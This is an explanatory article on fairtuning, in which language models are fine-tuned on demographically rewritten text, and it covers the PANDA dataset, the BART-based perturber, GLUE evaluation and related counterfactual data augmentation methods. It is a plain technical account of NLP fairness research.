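# Fairtuning: fine-tuning language models on demographically rewritten data, and its effect on GLUE performance

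## What is fairtuning, and what is GLUE?

Fairtuning is a way of training a language model for a task on texts rewritten to change the gender, race or age of the people in them, while keeping the correct answers the same. Qian, Ross and colleagues introduced the method in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), where NLP stands for natural language processing. They wanted classifiers whose answers stay the same when "he" becomes "she" or when Sue becomes Yitong. They also wanted to know how fairtuning affected ordinary accuracy, so they used GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a collection of English tasks that researchers have used to compare models since 2018.

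### Pretraining, fine-tuning and lexical shortcuts

Developers usually build a text classifier in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a neural network learns to predict words that the training program has blanked out of a large amount of ordinary text. Nobody has to label the text. The standard version of RoBERTa, one of the two models in the fairtuning experiments, learned from 160 gigabytes of text.

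Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that people have labelled, such as sentences from film reviews marked positive or negative. An algorithm compares the network's predictions with the labels and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to reduce the error. Qian and colleagues needed about three days on 256 graphics processors to pretrain a model, but only 5 to 45 minutes on eight processors to fine-tune it for a GLUE task.

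Fine-tuning cannot distinguish a good reason for a label from a coincidence. Suppose that in a collection of reviews, sentences containing "she" happen to be positive more often than sentences containing "he". Fine-tuning will give "she" a little positive weight because doing so lowers the training error. The resulting classifier may then label a lukewarm sentence about an actress positive and the same sentence about an actor negative. Qian and colleagues describe such demographic words as lexical "shortcuts". Measuring accuracy on new data often fails to expose them, because new data from the same source tend to contain the same coincidence.

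A model can also learn such associations in pretraining, before it sees any labelled examples. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) point out that "he is an engineer" appears in text more often than "she is an engineer", and that a system trained on such text will probably learn to link engineers with men. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) found that their measure of gender bias rose during training as the loss (the error that training minimises) fell. One would expect this if the stereotype helps the model fit its training data.

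### Counterfactual data augmentation

An obvious remedy is to break the coincidence in the data. Take the sentence "The doctor ran because he is late", which Lu and colleagues use to illustrate coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person. Here "he" is the doctor. Swap the pronoun to get "The doctor ran because she is late", and the right answer is still that the pronoun refers to the doctor. So one can add the swapped sentence to the training data and keep the old label. If $D$ is a set of texts $x$ with labels $y$, and $c$ is the operation that swaps the gendered words, the new training set is

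$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}.$$

To the extent that the swaps are clean, a pronoun's gender no longer helps a model predict the label. Lu and colleagues called this method counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). It cut their measure of occupational gender bias by 66 per cent in one coreference model, while the model's score on the ordinary, unswapped test set went from 67.2 to 67.4 out of 100.

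Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) published the same idea a few months earlier in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, and Lu's team credits them with finding it independently. They found that in OntoNotes, the standard training corpus for the task, more than 80 per cent of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun are male. They made a second copy of the corpus with the genders reversed and trained on both. To test the result, they wrote WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations, in which the pronoun's gender doesn't help identify the right answer but may well lead a model to a wrong one.

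On the harder type of WinoBias sentence, a neural system scored 74.9 when the right answer fitted the occupational stereotype and 47.7 when it went against it, an average of 61.3. The team then retrained the system on both corpora, with names masked and with word representations from which earlier researchers had removed gender associations. The scores became 62.4 and 60.3, and the average was still 61.3. The stereotype had raised the original system's score on one half of the test about as much as it lowered it on the other, so the average could not have revealed the system's reliance on it. On OntoNotes itself, the debiased system scored 0.7 of a point lower.

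Zhao and colleagues also tested the neural system on ordinary OntoNotes evaluation texts with the genders reversed. The system had not been trained on gender-swapped data, yet its score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Evidently, a system can learn a strong stereotype but seldom rely on it when the text offers better clues. GLUE also consists mostly of text that wasn't written to expose bias, which is a reason to expect fairtuning to change scores only modestly there too.

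Swapping words from a list works tolerably in English but badly in many other languages. In Spanish, *el ingeniero alemán es muy experto* (the German engineer is very skilled) has to become *la ingeniera alemana es muy experta*, which changes four words. Zmigrod and colleagues therefore built a model that starts from one changed noun, infers which other words must change with it and produces their new forms. Across four languages, training on the resulting sentences reduced gender stereotyping in language models by a factor of 2.5 on average. CDA still spread quickly, and *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) attributes its popularity to how simple it is to implement. Researchers are still refining it, as in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026).

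### What Qian and colleagues proposed

Fairtuning belongs to this family, but Qian and colleagues rewrite references to race and age as well as gender. Instead of fixed swapping rules, they use a neural network called the perturber, which they trained on PANDA, their dataset of 98,583 rewrites by human workers. CDA usually adds the altered texts to the originals, whereas fairtuning replaces the originals, so the training set stays the same size.

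They pretrained FairBERTa, a model with RoBERTa's design, on rewritten text, and they call fine-tuning on rewritten task data fairtuning. To measure fairness, they proposed the fairscore, the percentage of a classifier's predictions that change when the perturber rewrites the input, so a lower score is better. They claimed that models pretrained on rewritten text are typically fairer, that models fine-tuned on rewritten GLUE data show less demographic bias on those tasks, and that neither improvement comes at the expense of performance. On average, fairtuning lowered the fairscore by 0.84 percentage points, and average GLUE scores fell by less than one point. They were fairly careful about their conclusions, describing the work as "something of an existence proof" and warning against "fairwashing", or declaring a model safe because it has passed a simple and incomplete test.

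### The GLUE tasks

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built the GLUE benchmark from nine existing datasets. Most models at the time were designed for one task and performed poorly on others. The team wanted to reward models that transfer what they learn about language between tasks, so they deliberately included some tasks with little training data. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, while QQP has 364,000. Their best baseline model averaged 70.0 out of 100, and they concluded that existing methods could not solve GLUE.

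Qian and colleagues used six of GLUE's nine tasks. They say they left out the other three because too few of the examples contain references to people that the perturber could rewrite. This is plausible for WNLI, which has 71 validation examples, but less so for MNLI, which has nearly 20,000 and draws on fiction and transcribed speech.

The examples in the table are original texts that the team published beside their rewritten versions. The sizes come from the copies of GLUE distributed by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

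| Task | What the model has to judge | Example, with its label | Measure | Validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Whether a sentence is grammatical English | "John arranged for himself to get the prize." Acceptable | Matthews correlation | 1,043 |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | "his healthy sense of satire is light and fun" Positive | Accuracy | 872 |
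| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | How close two sentences are in meaning, on a scale up to 5 | "Senate confirms Janet Yellen as chair of US Federal Reserve" / "US Senate Confirms Janet Yellen as New Central Bank Chief" 4.2 | Pearson correlation | 1,500 |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing | "Do women cheat more than men?" / "Do more women cheat than men?" Not duplicates | Accuracy | 40,430 |
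| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Whether one text implies another | A report that the footballer Lee Trundle has signed an image-rights deal with his club / "Lee Trundle is in business with the League One club." Entailment | Accuracy | 277 |
| QNLI (a question-answering dataset recast as sentence pairs) | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question | "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?" / "Unfortunately this belief still lives on in Poland" Not entailment | Accuracy | 5,463 |

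In most of these cases, it is easy to see why the label should stay the same after a rewrite. For example, "Joanne arranged for herself to get the prize" is as grammatical as the sentence about John. But the labels are human judgements, and some are debatable. Many readers would call the two questions in the QQP pair the same.

Accuracy is the share of examples that the model gets right. It can be misleading on QQP, where about 63 per cent of the pairs are not duplicates, so a program that always answered "not duplicate" would score about 63. CoLA is also unbalanced, and GLUE scores it with the Matthews correlation, which compares predicted with true labels on a scale from −1 to 1 and gives 0 for uninformed guessing, even when one label is much more common than the other. STS-B uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship between the model's similarity scores and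 the human ones is to a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. A model that rated every pair exactly half a point too high would still score 1. Papers generally multiply both correlations by 100, so a score of 60 on CoLA means a correlation of 0.60, not that the model judged 60 per cent of the sentences correctly.

All the scores come from the validation sets, which are labelled examples held out from training. GLUE also has test sets, but their labels are hidden, so researchers have to upload predictions to the benchmark's website to get scores. Qian and colleagues give this as their reason for using validation data, and the practice is common. *EmbBERT* (2025), which presents a very small language model, uses the validation set as its test set for the same reason. However, researchers tend to choose settings such as the learning rate using the same examples they report scores on, as Qian's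 team did. This probably inflates all their scores a little, though it should affect ordinary fine-tuning and fairtuning to a similar degree.

The sizes in the last column affect how to interpret an average score. One point of accuracy is about 404 question pairs on QQP but fewer than three examples on RTE. The average counts the tasks equally, so three more errors on RTE lower it about as much as 400 more errors on QQP.

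### Where GLUE stands now

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the best systems scored at or above the estimated human level on GLUE within roughly two years of its release. The paper treats GLUE as a cautionary tale because the benchmark's scoring checks only whether a single predicted label matches the correct one, and because neural networks tend to learn brittle rules of thumb that happen to work on a fixed benchmark. A classifier that relies on the word "she" can therefore get the same GLUE score as one that ignores it.

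Researchers now use GLUE mainly to compare encoders. Rather than generate text, encoders such as RoBERTa turn it into numbers that a classifier or search engine can use. *NeoBERT* (2025) says the field has long known the benchmark's limitations, but still reports a score (89.0) because so many earlier encoders have one. As late as November 2026, *ModernELECTRA* (2026) compared new encoders on the GLUE validation sets.

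The gaps in these comparisons have become very small. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced the Ettin family of encoders and reported an average of 88.9 for the base-size version, against 88.4 for ModernBERT, a slightly older rival. *UltraBERT* (2026) evaluated the same Ettin model again and reported 88.8. Scores on single tasks differed more between the two papers. For a larger Ettin model on RTE, *Seq vs Seq* reported 92.8 and *UltraBERT* reported 91.7, a difference of about three examples out of 277. A change of about one point on RTE therefore means little by itself, whether it comes from a new encoder or from fairtuning. These recent averages are also not comparable with those of Qian and colleagues, who averaged over six tasks and left out MNLI and MRPC, both of which the newer averages include.

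## How is the rewritten text produced?

To make training data for fairtuning, a program has to find a word that refers to a person, change it, and then change everything else in the text that depends on it. The simplest programs skip the last step. They use a list of pairs, such as he/she and king/queen, and replace each listed word with the other word in its pair.

### Where word lists fail

A plain word list can't swap pronouns reliably. "Her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", and both uses appear in Qian and colleagues' example "unfortunately for her, I recently changed her schedule". A list that turns "her" into "him" produces "changed him schedule", and one that turns it into "his" produces "unfortunately for his". Software that labels parts of speech can solve this problem because it distinguishes possessives from objects. Singular "they" is harder because the verb has to change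 too. Swapping the pronoun in "he already is thinking about starting a Turkish breakfast" gives "they already is thinking". Adding the pair "he is"/"they are" to the list wouldn't help here, because "already" stands between the pronoun and the verb.

Other words refer to people only some of the time. A word list that treats "white" as a racial term will turn a white shirt into an Asian shirt, and it may change a description of a chess game so that a black pawn attacks a black bishop. Some earlier systems left out "black" and "white", so they couldn't rewrite many ordinary references to race. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) reports similar errors with gender. A word-list method turned one woman's "Bachelor and Masters" degrees into "Spinster and Mistresses". The method also changed a programmer's name from Laura to Anthony, but its list had no entry for "herself", so Anthony found his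 passion "after teaching herself some Python".

Qian and colleagues compare their perturber with two existing programs, AugLy and TextFlint, on the sentence "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". To change the subject from a woman to a man, a program should change "she" and the first "her" but keep the last "her", which refers to the friend.

| Program | "she bent over" | "her friends cheek" | "next to her" |
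|---|---|---|---|
| AugLy | he | him | him |
| TextFlint | she | her | her |
| Perturber | he | his | her |

AugLy changed the friend's gender as well and produced "him friends cheek", while TextFlint changed nothing. Only the perturber got all three right.

These are fairly weak baselines, though. *AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022) describes a library of more than 100 ways to alter audio, images, text and video, many of them modelled on what people do to social media posts, such as pasting an emoji over a picture. Swapping gendered words is one of its 16 text functions. TextFlint is also a general toolkit, for testing how well language software handles altered text. A program designed specifically for counterfactual data augmentation would have been a harder test.

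### PANDA

A neural network can learn to make these changes from examples, but in 2022 no collection of human rewrites was large enough to train one, so Qian and colleagues built PANDA. They took the original texts from BookCorpus (a collection of books), Wikipedia, the film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, and two datasets for textual entailment. Two of the GLUE tasks in the fairtuning experiments come from the same sources, SST-2 from the film reviews and QNLI from SQuAD. The perturber was therefore trained on text similar to what it later rewrote for those tasks, and it may do worse on unfamiliar material.

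Most sentences mention nobody whose gender, race or age one could change. To avoid paying people to read them, the team ranked the texts by a "perturbability score":

$$\text{perturbability}(s) = \frac{m_0 \cdot \mathrm{NER}(s) + m_1 \cdot |s \cap \mathcal{D}_d|}{|s|}$$

Here $s$ is the text and $|s|$ is its length. $\mathrm{NER}(s)$ comes from a named-entity recogniser, a program that finds names, and $\mathcal{D}_d$ is a dictionary of words for a demographic axis $d$, such as gender. The whole list had 785 terms, including first names. The weights $m_0$ and $m_1$ are adjustable. For example, "John arranged for himself to get the prize" has eight words. If the recogniser finds one name, the dictionary contains "John" and "himself", and both weights are 1, the score is (1 + 2)/8, or 0.375. Dividing by length keeps long texts from ranking high just because they are long. The team accepted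 many false alarms because workers would check the texts later, but the method could easily miss a text whose demographic words were not on the list.

The 524 workers, whom the team hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, then processed the texts in three stages over five months, with a different person at each stage:

1. A worker marked the words that carried information about gender, race or age.
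2. A second worker chose the attribute of each marked word from a menu, for example "woman" for "she". This also helped to establish which words referred to the same person.
3. A third worker received the text with one word highlighted and a target attribute, and rewrote it with as few changes as possible. For a sentence about King James and his daughter, the instruction was to change "king" and all references to him from man to woman, including the name if appropriate.

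The team picked out 163 reliable workers for the harder texts, and these people wrote about 70 per cent of the dataset.

| Axis | Attributes | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Man; woman; non-binary or underspecified | 70.0% |
| Race and ethnicity | Asian; Black; Hispanic; Native American (including Alaska Natives); Pacific Islander (including Hawaiians); white | 14.7% |
| Age | Child (under 18); young (18–44); middle-aged (45–64); senior (65 and over); adult of unspecified age | 14.6% |

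Gender is the most common axis because English marks it on common pronouns, whereas writers mention race or age only when they choose to. Within each axis, the attributes are roughly balanced. The categories are crude. "Non-binary" shares a label with "underspecified" because "they" often doesn't show which is meant, and the racial categories follow the US census, which classifies people of Arab descent as white.

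The team did not change words like "surgeon" and "pink", because they are only stereotypically male or female and the rewriting is meant to break that kind of association. Names are also unreliable evidence of a person's gender or race, but the team had them changed because earlier work had found that swapping names helps. Names caused some confusion. When the task was to make "Malcolm" African-American, some workers chose a new name and others kept the old one, reasoning that Malcolm might already be Black. The team accepted both answers.

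### The perturber

The perturber is a fine-tuned version of BART, a network with 406 million parameters that generates one text from another. BART was pretrained to repair damaged text, which suits a task where most words should stay unchanged. Fine-tuning it on PANDA took about four hours on eight graphics processors.

Each input consists of the word to change, the target attribute, a separator and the text, in that order. For the sentence about the kiss, the word is "she" and the target attribute is "man". The perturber learns $P(\tilde{s} \mid s, w, a_t)$, the probability of a rewritten text $\tilde{s}$ given the original $s$, the chosen word $w$ and the target attribute $a_t$. If an example has two parts, such as a question and a possible answer, the perturber receives them as one sequence, so that a person renamed in the question can get the same new name in the answer.

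The perturber generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, always choosing the most likely one, a method called greedy decoding. Qian and colleagues were surprised that beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once, did no better. They also tried T5, another text-to-text network. It scored slightly higher on some measures but generated text 16 times more slowly, and they needed speed because they also wanted to rewrite a large pretraining corpus.

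To measure quality, they compared each program's output with rewrites by people. BLEU and ROUGE-2 measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much two texts overlap in short sequences of words. Edit distance is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

| Program | BLEU (higher is better) | ROUGE-2 (higher is better) | Edit distance in words (lower is better) |
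|---|---|---|---|
| Perturber | 86.7 | 90.9 | 5.20 |
| AugLy | 80.6 | 87.2 | 7.88 |
| TextFlint | 72.3 | 78.3 | 9.25 |

The perturber scores highest on all three. A rewrite leaves most words alone, so even a program that did nothing would overlap heavily with the human version, and a gap of six BLEU points is therefore larger than it looks. Measuring overlap also lowers the scores of good rewrites that differ from the reference. "Queen Victoria" can become "King Victor" or "King Jacob", and when several workers rewrote the same text, only about 74 per cent of their versions matched the most common one exactly. Unlike the other two programs, the perturber had tens of thousands of examples from which to learn the workers' habits.

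The published examples vary in quality. In one, the narrator is about to turn eleven and the target age group is 18–44. The human worker changed "eleven" to "eighteen" but left "most boys my age". The perturber changed "eleven" to "twenty" and "boys" to "men", which is better. But when it had to make a "black Austin Powers" Asian, it kept the article "A" before "Asian", a mistake that Qian and colleagues say rule-based systems need special fixes to avoid.

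### Choosing what to rewrite

A separate procedure, which the paper calls Algorithm 1, determines whom the perturber rewrites by picking the word and the target at random.

1. The program finds the words that are in its dictionary: "lady", "her" and "grandson".
2. It pairs each word with every attribute on the axis except the one the word already has. "Lady" and "her" can each become a man or non-binary, and "grandson" can become a woman or non-binary. This makes six pairs.
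3. It draws one pair, each with a probability of 1/6.
4. It passes the text and the pair to the perturber. If the draw is "her" and "man", a good result would be "The gentleman gave his grandson a book."

If $a_w$ is the attribute that word $w$ already has, the set of pairs is

$$K = \{(w, t) : w \in s \cap \mathcal{D}_d,\ t \neq a_w\},$$

and the program draws $(w, t)$ uniformly from $K$ and keeps $\tilde{s} = \text{perturber}(s, w, t)$ in place of $s$.

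Only one person changes in each text, and the grandson in the example stays a grandson. The lady is twice as likely as he is to be changed, because two of the three words refer to her. In a long passage about one character, the program will usually pick that character. Uniform sampling also selects gender more often than race because gendered words are so common. For the fine-tuning datasets, Qian and colleagues therefore adjusted the sampling by frequency so that race was represented.

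In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran the original perturber on a new corpus of about 100 million words. Qian's team hadn't released the list of target words, so Trhlik and colleagues extracted a noisier one from the perturber's training data. They split the corpus into chunks of 128 tokens and, if the perturber left a chunk unchanged, tried other target words until something changed or the words ran out. They left out age because it produced more faulty rewrites. The perturber changed 84.9 per cent of the chunks, 79.0 per cent by gender and 5.9 per cent by race, or about 1 per cent for each racial category. In the example they print, it changes "Catherine" to "Cameron" both times and "she" to "he", but leaves "Joseph", the name of the person being addressed, unchanged.

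### Errors in the human rewrites

A network trained on human rewrites may also reproduce their faults. Four experts checked a random sample of 300 rewrites from PANDA, with two experts reviewing each rewrite. A problem counted if either reviewer noticed it, and a single rewrite could have several.

| Problem | Share of rewrites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a fact about the world | 44.7% | Queen Victoria becomes King Victor |
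| Incomplete or incorrect rewrite | 25.7% | "In her second year he neglected his medical studies" |
| Wrong word marked in the first stage | 18.7% | "Australian" marked as a race |
| Typos or unnatural wording | 18.0% | "Her young adult parents" |
| Wrongly left unchanged | 3.7% | A two-year-old who should have become an adult |

The most common problem is probably the least serious for training a classifier on GLUE. Whether a sentence about King Victor is grammatical, or implies another sentence about him, doesn't depend on whether he existed. The problem would matter a great deal for a system that detects misinformation, and Qian and colleagues advise against using the method for that purpose without more thought.

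Incomplete rewrites are more worrying. If a "he" survives in a text that is now about a woman, the classifier can still use it as a shortcut, which makes the rewrite less effective. On CoLA, where the task is to judge grammar, a missed pronoun can also make the label wrong: "Joanne arranged for himself to get the prize" is ungrammatical but would keep the label "acceptable". Typos can also make CoLA labels wrong, whereas a misspelt word in a film review rarely changes whether the review is positive.

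The remaining errors should do less damage. Workers in the third stage generally caught the wrongly marked words, and a text that nobody changed is an ordinary training example. Phrases like "young adult parents" make the training text less natural, but there is no obvious reason why they would occur more with one label than another, so relying on them would do little to improve a classifier's accuracy.

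A few swaps were offensive because they created new racial slurs or cast historically oppressed groups as oppressors. The team tried an automatic toxicity classifier, but it mostly flagged explicit passages that weren't harmful to any group. They instead reviewed the changed phrases by hand and removed 43 examples.

The experts audited human rewrites, but the fairtuning data come from the perturber, whose error rate could be higher or lower. Tokpo and Calders found that when they fine-tuned BART on the output of a word-list program, it reproduced the program's mistakes. Those mistakes are easy to learn because a word list repeats them every time. Workers' mistakes vary more, so the perturber may partly average them out, as it seems to have done with "boys" becoming "men". It is more likely to reproduce errors that many workers share, such as losing track of a person in a long passage.

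### Later generators

PANDA was expensive to collect and covers only English. Tokpo and Calders designed FairFlow to work without human rewrites. The user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he", and a classifier uses it to find other gendered words in a corpus. A second network then finds each word's counterpart. It converts the word's numerical representation into a form where only a few of the numbers encode gender, replaces those numbers with the average for the other gender, and converts the result back. The resulting dictionary contains sensible pairs like "aunt" and "uncle" and odd ones like "Jesus" and "Mary". After swapping words with this dictionary, the system uses ELECTRA to detect words that look wrong in context and BART to replace them. Finally, it fine-tunes another copy of BART on the pairs of original and corrected text.

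Tokpo and Calders measured fluency by perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model (here GPT-2) to predict. Lower scores mean more fluent text. On a set of biographies, the originals scored 41.0, the word-list rewrites 43.5 and FairFlow's rewrites 39.9. FairFlow's better score than the human originals calls for some caution, because predictable text can score well even if it has lost the original meaning. They also used a classifier to check whether the gender had changed. On the biographies, FairFlow and the word list both scored about 98.5 per cent, but on online comments FairFlow scored 70.7 per cent and the word list 79.0. They didn't compare FairFlow with the perturber, because the perturber changes one chosen person and FairFlow changes every gendered word.

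The method in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* also begins by swapping words. Llama-3-8B, a much larger model than BART, then rephrases each sentence with more context to make it read more like natural text. In the final filtering step, the small model to be trained on the text produces several rephrasings of each sentence, and the program groups those with the same meaning. If the meanings vary widely, the small model is presumably uncertain about the sentence's meaning, so the program discards the 30 per cent of sentences with the most variation.

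The team tested text quality indirectly, by training models on the sentences and measuring how often they still chose a meaningful phrase over a meaningless one. BERT did so 78.7 per cent of the time after training on the new text and 68.4 per cent after training on plain swaps. This is good evidence that the new text does less damage to a model, but it doesn't show that each rewrite is faithful. In 2024, Tokpo and Calders had already found that Llama-3-8B, when told to replace Catholic with Muslim in a text about a man who converted from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism, wrote that he converted from Islam to Islam. Adding context is also riskier for fairtuning than for general training text, because the new words might change the correct label.

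Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, kept the single-word swap and added checks. Their program first sets aside sentences with signs of political or historical content, where a swap would probably falsify a fact. A language model then chooses the replacement from a word list in 80 per cent of cases, and the choice is random in the rest. Finally, a language model checks the results and rejects those that are ungrammatical or factually wrong. One person judged a sample of 100 sentences, counting a decision as correct if the program made a good swap or rightly made none.

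| Attribute | Correct decisions, plain word list | Correct decisions, with checks | Sentences changed, plain word list | Sentences changed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 190,000 | 80,000 |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 18,000 | 1,300 |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 6,100 | 1,200 |

The plain version already used part-of-speech labels to disambiguate "her", but it still made the right decision on gender only 40 per cent of the time. Real text evidently poses many difficulties besides pronouns. The checks help a lot, but for age and religion they work mainly by blocking swaps, and the imbalance between groups in the data fell by only 6 or 7 per cent. Görge and colleagues explain that a pronoun's gender is often incidental, as in a sentence about an engineer who says she will review some code, whereas people tend to mention age or religion when it is relevant. This would also help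 explain why Trhlik and colleagues had trouble with age. When such a sentence has no good rewrite, a better generator can only avoid producing a bad one.

Researchers who only need test cases can discard many rewrites. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) describes a program that creates demographic variants of call transcripts, uses a prompted model to check that the meaning is unchanged, and discards the variants that fail. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), a language model inserts a fixed phrase about a person's attributes with minimal edits, and a second prompt filters out broken sentences and impossible combinations of age, gender and family role.

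## How is a model fairtuned, and why should that reduce bias?

To fairtune a model, one runs the perturber over a task's training set and then fine-tunes the model on the result. Qian and colleagues say they apply the perturber to "each training example", but their table of rewritten examples, presented as statistics on the fairtuning data, gives percentages for the validation sets. The fairtuning data must have come from the training sets, because the team scored accuracy on the original validation sets, and a model trained on lightly altered copies of those examples would have got nearly all of them right. On RTE, ten passes over the 277 validation examples would probably be enough to memorise the answers, but fairtuned models scored between 70 and 76 per cent, much the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

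The perturber does rewrite the validation sets too, but only so that the team can compute the fairscore.

### The training recipe

Let $D$ be a training set of $n$ texts $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and let $f$ be the whole rewriting procedure, including the random choice of a person and a target attribute. The fairtuning set is

$$\tilde{D} = \{(f(x_i), y_i) : (x_i, y_i) \in D\}.$$

Each rewrite replaces its original and keeps the original's label. If the procedure finds nobody to change, the example stays unchanged, so $f(x_i) = x_i$. $\tilde{D}$ therefore also has $n$ examples, which Qian and colleagues wanted for a fair comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. With twice as many examples, a model would get twice as many weight updates in each pass, and a better score might only reflect the longer training.

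After the rewriting, training is ordinary fine-tuning. If $h$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is the loss, ordinary fine-tuning minimises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$ and fairtuning minimises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(h(f(x_i)), y_i)$. Neither formula compares $h(x_i)$ with $h(f(x_i))$, so training never directly rewards the model for giving the same answer to both versions of a text. If its predictions become more consistent between versions, the cause has to be the changed statistics of the training data.

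The team chose its training settings by following the procedure that RoBERTa's developers published in 2019. The model makes ten passes, or epochs, over the training set. For each task, the team tried three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00003), which control how far each adjustment moves the weights, and two batch sizes (16 and 32), the number of examples processed before each adjustment. They kept the combination with the highest median validation accuracy over three runs. For the final scores, they trained from five random starting points and reported the median. This keeps one unlucky run from distorting a score, which is useful on RTE, where results varied more between runs, but the median doesn't show how large that variation was.

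"Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP" describes making one rewritten copy of each dataset. A fairtuned model therefore presumably trains on the same version of each text in all ten epochs, and never on the original if the perturber changed it.

Many texts mention no one whose demographics the perturber could change, so a fairtuning set always mixes rewritten and original text. Qian and colleagues published the proportions of each for the validation sets, and the proportions in the training sets are probably similar.

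| Task | Gender changed | Age changed | Race changed | All rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 32.9% | 13.2% | 0.8% | 47.0% |
| CoLA | 32.3% | 9.2% | 4.1% | 45.6% |
| STS-B | 20.2% | 12.2% | 4.5% | 36.9% |
| QNLI | 18.4% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 31.2% |
| SST-2 | 9.9% | 7.5% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| QQP | 8.3% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 20.5% |

Even on RTE, more than half of the examples are unchanged. The percentages alone are misleading, though, because the amount of rewritten text a model can learn from also depends on the size of the dataset. If these percentages also hold for the training sets, QQP supplies about 75,000 rewritten examples and RTE only about 1,200.

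The team adjusted the sampling so that changes of race would not be too rare, and this seems to have worked on most tasks. On QQP, changes of race are nearly as common as changes of gender. On RTE, however, they make up only 0.8 per cent of the validation set, which is about two examples. The same share of the training set would be about 20 examples, so fairtuning on RTE can hardly teach a model anything about race.

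### The four starting models

Qian and colleagues took four pretrained models, two versions of RoBERTa and two of FairBERTa, and fine-tuned each separately on the original and the rewritten task data. One version of each was pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text (BookCorpus and Wikipedia) and the other on 160 gigabytes. This let them test whether rewriting the pretraining text helps, whether rewriting the task data helps, and whether the two effects add up.

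FairBERTa has the same 12-layer architecture as the base-size RoBERTa, was trained in the same way, and is meant to differ only in its training text. According to its Hugging Face model card (the page that describes a released model), training hid 15 per cent of the words, and the larger corpus added news articles, web pages and stories to the books and Wikipedia. Before pretraining, the team cut the corpus into chunks and had the perturber change one randomly chosen person in each. As in fairtuning, the rewrites replaced the originals, so the corpus stayed the same size. The team trained one version of FairBERTa on the larger corpus for 500,000 steps and another on the smaller corpus for 100,000.

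Only one person changes per chunk, so how thoroughly this altered the corpus depends on the length of the chunks. Qian and colleagues give 256 tokens in the paper, but the model card lists 512, which would mean about half as many changes. Either way, a long chapter with a large cast keeps most of its original characters, so FairBERTa's training text is better described as partly rewritten than as balanced.

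The comparison at 16 gigabytes is cleaner because Qian and colleagues trained both models themselves with the same settings. At 160 gigabytes they trained only FairBERTa and used the RoBERTa that its developers had released, so small differences in training could account for some of the gap. FairBERTa did better than RoBERTa on several but not all tests of the pretrained models themselves.

### Replacing texts or adding to them

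In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar and colleagues describe several ways to use swapped text. Two-sided augmentation adds swapped copies to the originals, one-sided augmentation uses only the swapped copies, and substitution swaps only some texts, chosen at random. Fairtuning is closest to one-sided augmentation, which is a little odd because that method doesn't obviously remove a bias.

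Suppose a training set contains 1,000 film reviews that mention women, 70 per cent of them positive, and 1,000 that mention men, 50 per cent of them positive. (The numbers are invented, and the example is not from Qian and colleagues.) Gender words then help predict whether a review is positive, so ordinary fine-tuning will give them some weight.

If we add a gender-swapped copy of every review, 2,000 reviews will mention women. These are the 1,000 originals, of which 700 are positive, and 1,000 that used to be about men, of which 500 are positive. In total, 1,200 of the 2,000 are positive, or 60 per cent. The share is also 60 per cent for men, so gender no longer helps to predict the label.

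But if each swapped review replaces its original, the 1,000 reviews that mention women are the ones that used to mention men, and 50 per cent of them are positive. For men the figure is now 70 per cent. A model can still use gender to predict sentiment as well as before, but it would now associate positive reviews with men rather than women.

| Training set | Positive reviews among those mentioning women | Positive reviews among those mentioning men |
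|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 70% | 50% |
| Originals plus swapped copies | 60% | 60% |
| A random half swapped | about 60% | about 60% |
| All swapped | 50% | 70% |

Swapping a random half balances the dataset without making it larger. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) proposed this method, counterfactual data substitution, for a different reason in *It's All in the Name*. They were training word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and worried about the unusual statistics of a duplicated corpus, where almost every word occurs an even number of times and no word occurs just once. So they swapped each document with a probability of 0.5.

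Substitution worked about as well as duplication. One of their tests measured how strongly the embeddings linked art with women and mathematics with men, with 0 meaning no link. On Wikipedia, the original score was 1.64. With their improved method of swapping names, duplication lowered it to 1.06 and substitution lowered it to 1.05.

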